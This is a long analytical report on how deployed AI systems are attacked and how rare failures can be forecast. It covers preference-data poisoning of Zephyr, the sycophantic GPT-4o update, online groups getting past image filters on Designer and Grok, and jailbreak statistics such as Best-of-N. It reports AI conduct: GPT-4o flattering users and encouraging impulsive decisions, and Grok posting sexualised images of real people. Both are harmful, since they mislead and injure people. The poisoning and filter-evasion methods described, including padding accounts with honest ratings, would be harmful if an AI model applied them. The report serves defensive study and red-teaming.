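The attacker tries to get the model to give a false answer some of the time, and praises it when it does. He can choose which of the model's own sentences to praise, but he can't insert a sentence into the training data. Praise has the most effect on an answer that the model gives only some of the time, since an answer it always gives has little room to become more likely.

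The researchers used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and a training method called KTO that learns from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. KTO works with the quantity

r = log(probability of the answer now ÷ probability of the answer before the update)

A thumbs-up pushes r higher and a thumbs-down pushes it lower, relative to how far the model as a whole has drifted. Most runs used 2,000 rated answers. The attacker supplied 200, and the other 1,800 came from a standard public dataset that stood in for honest users.

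After training, the researchers asked the model an ordinary question about the attacker's subject and had it choose between a true and a false statement. Before the attack, it accepted false claims about an invented animal 5 per cent of the time. Afterwards, the figure was 51 per cent, or 65 per cent if the attacker had also included the ordinary question in his prompts. For made-up financial news, such as a sudden crash in share prices, acceptance rose from 34 to 81 per cent. For code that skips a security check when connecting to a website, it rose to 53 per cent. The model's scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who relied only on such tests would have missed the attack.

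A model's choice between two statements is easier to influence than its free writing. On open-ended programming tasks, the model wrote the insecure code in 60 per cent of its solutions. But on open questions about the animal or the news, its answers reverted to what it had learned before the poisoning, even in runs with up to 5,000 ratings, 40 per cent of them poisoned. A preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000 produced the false claims 16 per cent of the time. The attack seems better at making a model more likely to do something it already can, such as skipping a check, than at teaching it a new fact.

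The result also depends on the training method. Under DPO, a common alternative that learns from pairs of answers, the model picked the false choice about 11 per cent of the time and made the false claims in 5 per cent of open answers. This effect looks much weaker than KTO's, though Hillel and colleagues call the two comparable.

The most important finding of the poisoning experiment is that a small number of poisoned ratings can affect the model even when honest ratings far outnumber them. With only 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73 per cent of the time, although companies have generally assumed that one person's ratings get lost among everybody else's. The researchers' explanation is that the poisoned ratings all push the model in one direction, while honest ratings on other subjects, such as recipes, hardly push against them.

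### What the attack assumes, and what would weaken it

The experiment assumes that a provider trains directly on ratings from the public, does not filter out the attacker's conversations, and has few honest ratings on the same subject. Hillel and colleagues trained only small models. They could not retrain GPT-5, a much larger model, but they did check that it could be led to give a chosen false answer, which it did 43 per cent of the time. They acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not examine.

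Several defenses should make the attack harder, though the experiment tested none of them. A provider could limit how many ratings it uses from each account. With a limit of five, an attacker would need 40 accounts to submit 200 poisoned ratings. The provider could also drop batches of nearly identical prompts, or answers that only repeat text the user supplied, though this would also discard some innocent requests to repeat or rewrite something. It could score users for trustworthiness, as Meta did, or train a reward model partly on paid labels instead of relying on public ratings alone.

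A red team with access to the training process could also feed poisoned ratings to a copy of the model before release and see what it learns. Each of the experiment's training runs took less than an hour on one high-end chip, though a larger model would cost much more to train.

### GPT-4o's flattering update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, though no adversary was involved. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

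The GPT-4o update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings had probably made things worse because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. The company did not isolate the effect of the ratings, so they are a likely contributor and not a proven sole cause. In its first statement, which Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

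The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. It also did well in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave it to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, but a model can also flatter users who have no malicious intent.

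A deeper problem with the A/B test was that OpenAI judged the new model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also one of the signals used to train it. If people like flattery, a flattering model does well in both training and the trial. A larger trial of the same kind would have made OpenAI more confident in the result without correcting this bias.

Before each launch, experienced OpenAI staff talk to the new model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off, but none named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the model's good metrics than to these vague misgivings, which it later called "the wrong call".

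After the rollout finished on 25 April, OpenAI staff monitored the model for two days and decided by Sunday that it needed correcting. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Monitoring real use over a weekend had revealed problems that the tests missed. The repair was simple because OpenAI still had the old model and could discard everything the new one had learned.

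OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B test results look good. It added tests for sycophancy, said it would give more weight to its testers' impressions, and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. These changes address the failure that had just happened, but other kinds of failure are harder to prevent because a company can only write tests for faults it has thought of.

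The GPT-4o case shows that ratings from ordinary, honest users can help change a deployed model's behavior in ways its release tests miss. It is weaker evidence about a hostile group, which would be far smaller than ChatGPT's user base. However, half a billion people could see that GPT-4o had become sycophantic, and a group with a narrower aim would attract less notice.

### A small group and a narrow subject

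Suppose a company trains its chatbot on a million ratings a month, and 200 people want the chatbot to recommend an unproven food supplement. Each of them gives a thumbs-up to five answers that praise the supplement. Their 1,000 ratings make up 0.1 per cent of the total.

Few other people ask about the supplement, so honest users rate only 250 answers that praise it, and approve of 25 (10 per cent). The group supplies the other 1,000 of the 1,250 ratings on the subject (80 per cent), which raises the approval rate for praising the supplement to 82 per cent (1,025 of 1,250). The approval rate over all subjects changes by at most about a tenth of a percentage point, too little for anyone to notice.

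The same group would have very little effect on a popular subject. With 50,000 honest ratings and the same 10 per cent approval, the group's 1,000 votes would raise the rate only to 11.8 per cent. A subject's protection depends on how many honest people rate answers about it, and hardly at all on the total number of ratings across all subjects.

The filters that Ju and colleagues tested might not catch this group. If each member also gives 20 honest ratings on other subjects, only 5 of that person's 25 ratings (20 per cent) are suspicious, and a rule that removes users with more than 30 per cent suspicious ratings would keep all 200 members. Checking each rating separately could backfire, because a model trained on these ratings would learn that praise for the supplement usually gets a thumbs-up and might flag the 225 honest thumbs-down as suspicious.

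Counting ratings by subject would work better here, because a subject that normally draws 250 ratings has suddenly drawn 1,250. The company could then pay someone to check the answers before training on them. There would be some false alarms, since a television programme about the supplement could cause the same jump. The count could also miss a patient group that spread its ratings over a year.

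An approval rate of 82 per cent does not mean that the chatbot would recommend the supplement 82 per cent of the time. Its earlier training would make it less likely to do so, as Zephyr's did when it answered open questions about the invented animal. The size of this effect would vary with the model and the subject, and could be measured only by experiment.

### Poisoning the web

Some people try to poison AI models without using them, through the web pages that developers collect as training text. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined Poison Fountain, a service that generates faulty text and code. Website owners send AI companies' crawlers (programs that collect web pages) to the service, which produces new material for every request. The campaign has one very active organiser, its developer, who wrote more than half of the posts in the service's Reddit forum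 and announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026. Such efforts are still rare. Of 3,312 Reddit posts about actions against AI, 4.6 per cent concerned data poisoning.

The researchers found defects in 66.5 per cent of the code samples they checked by hand, yet 93.6 per cent of the service's code passed a public set of filters for training data, about the same share as ordinary code. The filters check whether code looks right, but not whether it works. For text, the share that passed ranged from 0.1 to 51 per cent, depending on the filters. Very little of this material seems to have spread so far. Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, stored 14 documents from Poison Fountain's feed in the first half of 2026. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the output, so its effect is unknown. They cite earlier work in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to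 plant a hidden trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters, but those documents were all designed to teach the model the same thing. Poison Fountain's mistakes differ from page to page, which makes them hard to filter out but probably also less likely to teach a model any particular falsehood.

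## Online groups and image generators: Microsoft Designer and Grok

Even if a system does not learn from its users, they can defeat its safeguards by learning from each other. In January 2024, members of online groups got commercial image generators, probably including Microsoft Designer, to make sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift. Two years later, users of the social network X had its chatbot Grok post an estimated three million sexualised images in 11 days, many of them altered photographs of real people. The groups that targeted Designer had to work out how to get past its filters, while most of Grok's users only had to ask for the images.

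### How a group gets past a filter

Designer turns written descriptions into pictures, and Microsoft built it partly on OpenAI's DALL-E 3. OpenAI told GeekWire that it had removed the most explicit pictures from the model's training data. In its own products, OpenAI also refused forbidden requests and checked every image before the user saw it.

People can describe the same picture in many ways, and a filter that blocks one description may let another through. When someone in a group posts a wording that works, often with the picture as proof, others try it with different targets and report which versions failed. Once the company has blocked that wording, each refusal gives members a hint about what the new filter blocks, and they can work together to get around it.

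Members of a group can also build on each other's failed attempts. The New York Times' *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (2024) reports that one user on the 4chan thread that led to the Swift images complained that a prompt had produced a celebrity in a swimsuit instead of nude. A red-teamer might have recorded that result as a success for the filter, even though the next person in a group can start from the near miss.

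### The Taylor Swift images

Graphika, a firm that studies disinformation, traced the images to daily competitions on 4chan. For weeks, users had competed to find words that would get sexual pictures of famous women past the filters, as Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* (2024) described. The thread listed DALL-E, Microsoft Designer and Bing Image Creator, and included an instruction to share "tips and tricks to find new ways to bypass filters". Users who succeeded got compliments and requests for their prompts. Some AI developers later ran similar public contests, but nobody reported the results of the 4chan competitions to the companies.

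Cristina López G., an analyst at Graphika, said these users treated new restrictions as "just another obstacle to 'defeat'". If so, a filter that would discourage a casual user gave this group a new challenge. The group targeted several actresses, singers and politicians more often than Swift.

The first sexually explicit image of Swift appeared on the 4chan thread on 6 January. Images reached the messaging app Telegram on 17 January and X a day later. One stayed on X for 17 hours and drew more than 45 million views, a figure OODA Loop (2024) took from The Verge. X then blocked searches for Swift's name for several days. Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* points out that researchers had repeatedly seen people organise such campaigns on Telegram and spread the results on X. A company that monitors only its own product can't see this planning, only the requests that users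 make. But the 4chan thread was public, so Microsoft could have read it, as Graphika did.

On 25 January, the news site 404 Media reported that the images had come from 4chan and from a Telegram group whose members used Designer. By the end of that week Microsoft had strengthened its safeguards. The company told 404 Media that it had large teams working on filters, monitoring and abuse detection, and that repeat offenders could lose access (*Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*).

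Microsoft said it had found no evidence that Designer made the images, according to Neowin's *A Microsoft AI engineer claims he found security guardrail issues*, and that it had made the changes "out of extreme caution". OpenAI said the images had not come from its tools. The case against Designer rests on which tools the Telegram group usually used and the 4chan thread recommended. This is good circumstantial evidence, but it cannot show which product made a particular image.

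### What Microsoft and OpenAI knew

On 1 December 2023, five weeks before the first Swift image, Microsoft engineer Shane Jones reported a way around some of DALL-E 3's safeguards. Microsoft's security desk closed the case the same day and suggested he tell OpenAI. He did so on 9 December, heard nothing, and on 14 December published a letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the model. He says Microsoft's legal department made him delete it. After the Swift images spread, he wrote to members of Congress that this was the kind of abuse he had warned about.

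Both companies told GeekWire that they had investigated Jones's technique and that it did not get past their safety systems. The disagreement may partly be about what counts as getting past them, since a technique can get through one filter and still fail at the next. There is no evidence that anyone on 4chan used his technique. His report shows that Microsoft had been warned about this type of misuse, but not that the company knew about the wordings that worked in January.

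Jones (2024), in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, also quotes OpenAI's October 2023 safety report on DALL-E 3, which disclosed that an early version of the model sometimes produced suggestive images, especially of women, in response to harmless prompts. Jones found that Copilot Designer, Designer's successor in name, still did this in early 2024. Producing such images by accident is a different fault from producing them for users who seek them, but it suggests that cleaning the training data had not removed the model's ability to make them, so the companies were relying on the outer filters to contain it.

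Those filters seem to have differed between products. Jones told the Associated Press that people who made images through ChatGPT would not get the same harmful results, although both products used the same model (Fortune, 2024). If he was right, Microsoft could have had better protection at launch by copying OpenAI's filters.

The companies knew of the general risk and released the product believing their filters would work. Testing missed the particular wordings that got past those filters. More red-teaming would probably have found some of them, but it could not have found those that users invented in response to filters Microsoft had not yet written.

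### Grok's public replies

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns X. Anyone on X can mention Grok in a reply, and it answers in the same thread. Newswav reported that on 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering photographs, including those of real people. Users began replying to pictures of women and children, asking Grok to remove their clothes or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results.

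Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, explain how Grok on X differed from older tools. Someone who wanted a fake nude used to need a suitable program, a photograph, a private place to generate the image and somewhere else to publish it. On X, they only needed to post a single reply. The replies also served as a forum, because everyone who saw the picture could see the request that had produced it and try the same words on someone else. Some users traded more advanced tips on Telegram, according to Indicator, but most had no need to.

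The surge began on 31 December, when Musk posted a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok produced 311,762 images in the nine days before his posts and more than 4.4 million from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report these figures in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, using data from an analytics company that collects posts on X. As with Tay, it is debatable how coordinated this was, since many users were probably just following a craze that the site's owner had helped to start.

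### Counting the images

Several groups tried to measure how many of the images were sexual. The first was the non-profit AI Forensics, which published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) on 5 January, during the surge. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which campaigns against online abuse, made the most widely quoted estimate. Fontana and colleagues counted the images later, after X had restricted the feature.

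| Who counted | Period | Sample | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December–1 January | about 20,000 images | people in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | 525,000 images | sexualised images of women | at least 41% |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | 20,000 random images | sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | 50,041 conversations in which Grok made an image | a user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and got one | about 3% |

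Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. Applying their figure of 41 per cent to all 4.4 million images gives 1.8 million sexual images of women. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the CCDH classed 12,995 of the 20,000 images in its sample as sexualised. Applying that share to about 4.6 million images gives its estimate of three million.

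The CCDH's other well-known figure, 23,000 sexualised images of children, is less precise because it is extrapolated from 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone means the true number could be from about 19,000 to 28,000, and any mistakes in judging age would add to the uncertainty.

All of the January counts are based on how images look and don't account for consent. The CCDH counted swimwear as sexual, so Musk's picture of himself would qualify. But the counts also leave out anything people made privately in Grok's app and on its website. Even if half of the CCDH's three million images were jokes or had the subject's consent, the rest would far exceed the 43,000 videos that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes, had at its peak in 2023.

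### Each restriction and what still worked

On 3 January, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from Grok's account admitting "lapses in safeguards" and promising an urgent fix, though a chatbot's post is poor evidence of what its makers were doing. X's own statement that week put the responsibility on users. TechSpot quoted it as saying anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, which could include permanent suspension.

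X imposed the first real restriction on 8 January (9 January in some accounts), when it limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but the paywall reduced abuse only by reducing use, and anyone who paid could carry on. In an audit that Fontana and colleagues discuss, Lefkowitz argued that X was now making money from the feature without having dealt with the risk.

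On 14 January, X said that it would no longer let anyone use Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but would still put women in similar garments. The app and the website still made sexual content in private. X was also slow to remove old images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still on X on 15 January, and that some remained available through a direct link after X deleted the posts.

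The 3 per cent that Fontana and colleagues measured in February and March suggests that the restrictions were very effective, but their definition was narrower than the CCDH's, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Successful requests were often for small edits to the clothing, the pose or the scene. Three quarters of the conversations combined two or more kinds of change, many of which would look harmless alone. A filter that judges each instruction separately will miss some of these combinations, so Fontana and colleagues recommend safeguards that consider the whole conversation, including the pictures.

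These conversations are hard to identify reliably. The researchers first had an AI model screen the conversations, and it flagged 2,643, but a human reviewer confirmed only 1,526. If X had blocked everything the model flagged, about 42 per cent of the blocks would have been mistakes, though they would have affected only about 2 per cent of harmless conversations. The researchers themselves sometimes disagreed about whether an image was intimate or showed a real person.

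Acting against accounts might have been easier. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and the 170 users with more than one case accounted for 56 per cent of the total. If X had banned each user after the first confirmed case, and none had come back under another name, about 45 per cent of the cases in the sample would not have happened. But X had threatened suspensions only for illegal content, and some of these images may have been legal where the user lived.

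In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on the Grok platform.

### A fault that needed no discovery

A red team could have found the flaw in Grok with one plain request. It's unclear whether xAI's testers tried one. Either the company released the feature knowing what it would do, or its testers skipped the most obvious test of a tool for editing photographs of people. xAI had reason to run that test, since the first Swift images had appeared almost two years earlier and the company had itself introduced a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content in August 2025.

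The company knew about the abuse by the first days of January at the latest, because the pictures were appearing on its own site, but it left the feature open to everyone for several more days. Grok is therefore mainly a case of product decisions to allow edits of strangers' photographs, publish the results automatically, and continue after the abuse had become obvious. More time for red-teaming would have helped only if someone had been willing to delay the launch because of the findings.

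X says it has "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Imran Ahmed, who runs the CCDH, called the episode "industrial-scale abuse of women and girls" and said that no earlier tool had been so easy to use or reached so many people. Musk sued the CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech and lost, but an appeal was pending in January 2026. Marsh argues in *Sexualized images on X* that the focus on Grok is too narrow, because X also carries posts that promote other undressing tools. He says X blocked his organisation's research into them.

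### The regulators

Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into X in January 2026. It can fine the company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The European Commission began a formal investigation soon afterwards under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Some countries, of which Malaysia was the best known, acted faster by banning Grok. OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026) notes that new safety measures led some countries to lift their bans.

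The formal investigations have been much slower. Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its Grok case in October, a month after warning all platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against intimate deepfakes. An EU ban on AI undressing tools took effect at the start of December. That week, Vergnolle (2026) called the Commission's investigation a "critical stress test" in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, and asked whether Europe needed more rules or only had to enforce its existing ones.

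### How fast each side moved

The 4chan competitions ran daily, while Microsoft announced stronger safeguards about 20 days after the first Swift image. Most of that delay came before Microsoft noticed the problem or decided to act, because it made the changes within days of the press report. Microsoft may also have blocked other wordings earlier in January without announcing it. The thread's call for "new ways" to get past the filters suggests that old ones kept failing.

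Mass abuse of Grok's image-editing feature began within two days of its launch. X took 10 days to restrict the feature to paying users and 16 to forbid the edits. Within about another week, reporters found requests that still worked. Unlike Microsoft, X did not need to detect the abuse, so almost all of this delay was its own choice.

Even a quick and complete fix covers only one product. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 24,105 sexual fakes from a 4chan board between late January and early March 2026. They found that more than half showed people who were not celebrities, and that most were made with open models. People can run these models on their own computers, where no company can add a filter or suspend users.

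Skilled users on 4chan and Reddit also teach newcomers. Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, analysed 282,154 comments on 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments on Reddit from the second half of 2025. They linked 56.3 per cent of the cases in which a newcomer became a creator to "educators", users who write guides, share files and help troubleshoot problems. Some of those newcomers would no doubt have become creators without help. But guides stay useful after their writers leave, so the knowledge would remain available even if the most active users were removed.

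## Predicting rare failures from a small test

Once one member of a forum finds a working attack, everyone there can use it, so a developer needs to know how likely anyone is to find one. Before release, the developer has only the results of a limited test, often with few or no failures. Basic probability shows how much the developer can infer from those results about a system that will receive millions of hostile requests.

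### The chance of at least one failure

Suppose that each hostile request makes the system fail with probability p, and that requests do not affect each other. The system withstands one request with probability 1 − p, and n requests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the probability p that an attempt causes a failure is one in a million, 100,000 attempts have a 9.5 per cent chance of causing at least one failure. With 100 million attempts, a failure is almost certain. On average, n attempts cause n × p failures, so 100 million attempts would cause about 100.

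Many tests are much smaller than 100,000 attempts. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520. The table gives the chance that tests of different sizes would reveal at least one failure.

| True failure rate | 520 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts | 1 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
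| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 9.5% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.05% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

The value of p also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares a strict definition, which covers only harmful answers, with broader ones that also count incoherent answers and failures to refuse. One model gave incoherent answers 6.1 per cent of the time. Counting those would add about six million failures over 100 million requests.

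### What a test with no failures shows

Suppose a test of n attempts finds no failures. To see how high p could still be, statisticians usually look for the rate at which such a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

When a test produces no failures, the "rule of three" estimates the upper limit on the failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence, as three divided by the number of attempts. After 100,000 attempts without a failure, the limit is 3 in 100,000. A system that failed at that rate would fail about 3,000 times in 100 million hostile requests.

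*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that a test that finds no failures is good evidence about common failures but very poor evidence about rare ones. If a developer runs 520 prompts and sees no failures, the odds that the model's failure rate is 0.5 per cent rather than 1 per cent rise by a factor of about 14. The same result raises the odds that the rate is one in 20,000 rather than one in 10,000 by less than 3 per cent.

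The number of attempts can also be misleading, because test sets often contain many rewordings of one request, which tend to succeed or fail together. If the prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, Kaur's correction reduces 100,000 attempts to the equivalent of about 29,000 independent ones, which raises the upper limit to roughly one in 10,000.

When a red-teamer bases each message on the last answer, the attempts are not independent, and Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. So even if all 6,500 of Trajectory Labs' requests to Fable 5.1 had failed, the rule of three would not give a limit of 3 in 6,500.

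One failed campaign can still be strong evidence that a model is safe. If a red team would break 90 per cent of unsafe models but only 10 per cent of safe ones, a failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. In Kaur's example, a fixed test set would need about 4,400 prompts to provide equally strong evidence. The 90 and 10 per cent figures are invented, though. A red team would have to attack a model known to be unsafe to learn its real success rate against unsafe models, and developers almost never report such a rate.

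### When one success serves everyone

Suppose that a jailbreak takes 1,000 hours of searching to find on average, and that every hour is equally likely to produce it. The chance of finding it within t hours is

1 − e^(−t/1,000)

If a failure occurs on average once in every 1,000 hours of use, testers who spend 400 hours have a 33 per cent chance of seeing it. If 10,000 users spend an hour each, the chance that at least one of them sees it is 99.995 per cent. If they all start at once, one of them will first see it after six minutes on average.

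Suppose each of 10,000 users has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a jailbreak alone. About 10 of them would have it if they kept their discoveries to themselves, but if they shared, all 10,000 would have it as soon as one person succeeded.

If the testers fail to find a jailbreak, the company learns little about how long the crowd would need to find one. Suppose the company had thought it equally likely that finding the jailbreak takes 1,000 hours or 100,000 hours on average. After 400 hours of testing without success, the probability that it takes 1,000 hours falls only from 50 to 40 per cent.

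The example wrongly treats all hours as equal. Users repeat each other's attempts, and if only one hour in 25 goes into something new, the crowd's 10,000 hours amount to 400 and it does no better than the testers. Testers may also be far more skilled. If a professional gets as much done in an hour as 25 ordinary users, 400 hours of testing are equivalent to 10,000 hours of ordinary use, and the testers will almost surely find the jailbreak before release.

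On the other hand, attackers improve as they learn from near misses, as users did on the 4chan thread, and get better tools. An hour of searching in the sixth month may therefore achieve as much as many hours in the first. We cannot calculate which of these effects is largest, but public bounties give some evidence because they can show how long outsiders took to succeed.

### How success grows with repeated attempts

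*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) studied an attack that needs almost no skill. A program repeats a harmful request with small random changes until the model gives a harmful answer. Of 159 requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6 per cent when each was made once in plain form, 41 per cent within 100 altered attempts and 78 per cent within 10,000.

If every request had the same chance of success, a rate of 41 per cent after 100 attempts would imply more than 99 per cent after 1,000. The real growth was much slower because requests differ. The easy ones succeed early, and the attacker is left with the hard ones. Hughes and colleagues found that the results roughly followed a power law:

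−log(success rate after N attempts) = a × N^(−b)

The researchers estimated the constants a and b for each model. Sonnet's figures at 100 and 10,000 attempts give a value of about 0.28 for b. If the pattern continued, 100,000 attempts would succeed on about 88 per cent of the requests. When the researchers fitted the law to the first 1,000 attempts, its predictions for up to 10,000 attempts were off by 4.6 percentage points on average. The predictions were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break.

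The attack also shows that a shared jailbreak does not have to work every time to be useful. When the researchers reused prompts that had succeeded once, they got a harmful answer only about 20 per cent of the time. At that rate, someone who tries such a prompt ten times has an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

A user can sometimes get a harmful answer just by repeating the same question enough times, without rewording it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the questions when each was asked once, and at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent when each was asked 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 18 per cent.

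A tester who can afford only 100 attempts per request might estimate each request's success rate and put it into 1 − (1 − p)^n. This goes wrong for requests that never succeeded in the test, because the formula then gives them no chance of ever succeeding. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead estimate how the success rates are spread over all the requests, including those too low to show up in the test. To go from n attempts to a larger number N, they use

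failure rate after N = failure rate after n × (n ÷ N)^α

where failure means that the attack has not worked, and α comes from the estimated spread. If 40 per cent of requests have resisted 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 16 per cent will resist 1,000. In tests with three kinds of attack on two models, forecasts from 100 attempts to 1,000 missed by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method.

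Feng and colleagues also found that a short test can rank attacks wrongly. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text were less effective than a trained attacking model on a single attempt, but more effective by the fifteenth.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law. He argues that the exponent rises slowly as attempts accumulate, so a fixed exponent would underestimate a very persistent attacker. This would fit Hughes and colleagues' low forecasts for the weakest models. Biroli's alternative predicted results at 10,000 attempts from tests with up to 100 variations of each prompt. However, most of his experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an ordinary user cannot do, and all used small open models.

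None of this work describes a crowd very well. The formulas apply to independent attempts, whereas people on a forum build on what others have tried. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) warns that even an automated count means little unless the attempts are different, and recommends reporting how many distinct answers they produced. Attempts also vary in the effort they take, by orders of magnitude according to *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026), which proposes measuring an attacker's effort in computing power rather than number of attempts.

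### Forecasting from near misses

A test with no failures is more informative if the testers measure how close each prompt came to causing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model gives a particular kind of bad answer to it. A prompt that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.001, but it will probably look safe to a tester who tries it once.

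The direct way to estimate how often a prompt produces a bad answer is to collect many answers and count the bad ones, but this takes a lot of computation when bad answers are rare. The researchers mostly used a shortcut. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, so they wrote one harmful sentence in advance and multiplied the model's probabilities for each word in it. This takes a single run of the model but ignores every other way of giving the same information.

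The researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. From each set they drew a test sample of 100 to 1,000 prompts and used it to predict the most dangerous prompt in a separate group of 10,000 to 90,000. The separate group was up to 900 times the size of the sample.

To make a forecast, they first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

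ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher score means a more dangerous prompt. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict things like record floods, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of this share falls in nearly a straight line among the highest scores:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. The most dangerous of n prompts should score close to the level that one prompt in n exceeds. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n gives

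ψ = −(log n + b) ÷ a

and the forecast probability is p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

Suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight-line trend continues, it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, to about 2.67 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. A probability of 10^−1.78 is about 1.7 per cent, so the most dangerous of 100,000 prompts would work about once in 60 tries, compared with once in 10,000 for the most dangerous prompt in a test of 1,000.

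Jones and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary prompts largely determine its forecast. The table shows the average errors for dangerous substances, converted from a logarithmic scale into factors.

| What they forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the most dangerous prompt | about 50-fold | about 235-fold |
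| Share of prompts above a danger threshold | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one bad answer, from a test of 1,000 | about 20-fold | about 330-fold |

For the most dangerous prompt, the line's forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. It was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for the bell curve's forecast. A forecast that is too low may lead a company to release an unsafe model.

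Many of the probabilities were tiny, so a 50-fold error is less serious than it sounds. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. These forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Assuming that the most dangerous prompt after release would be no worse than the most dangerous one in the test gave an error of about a factor of 3.

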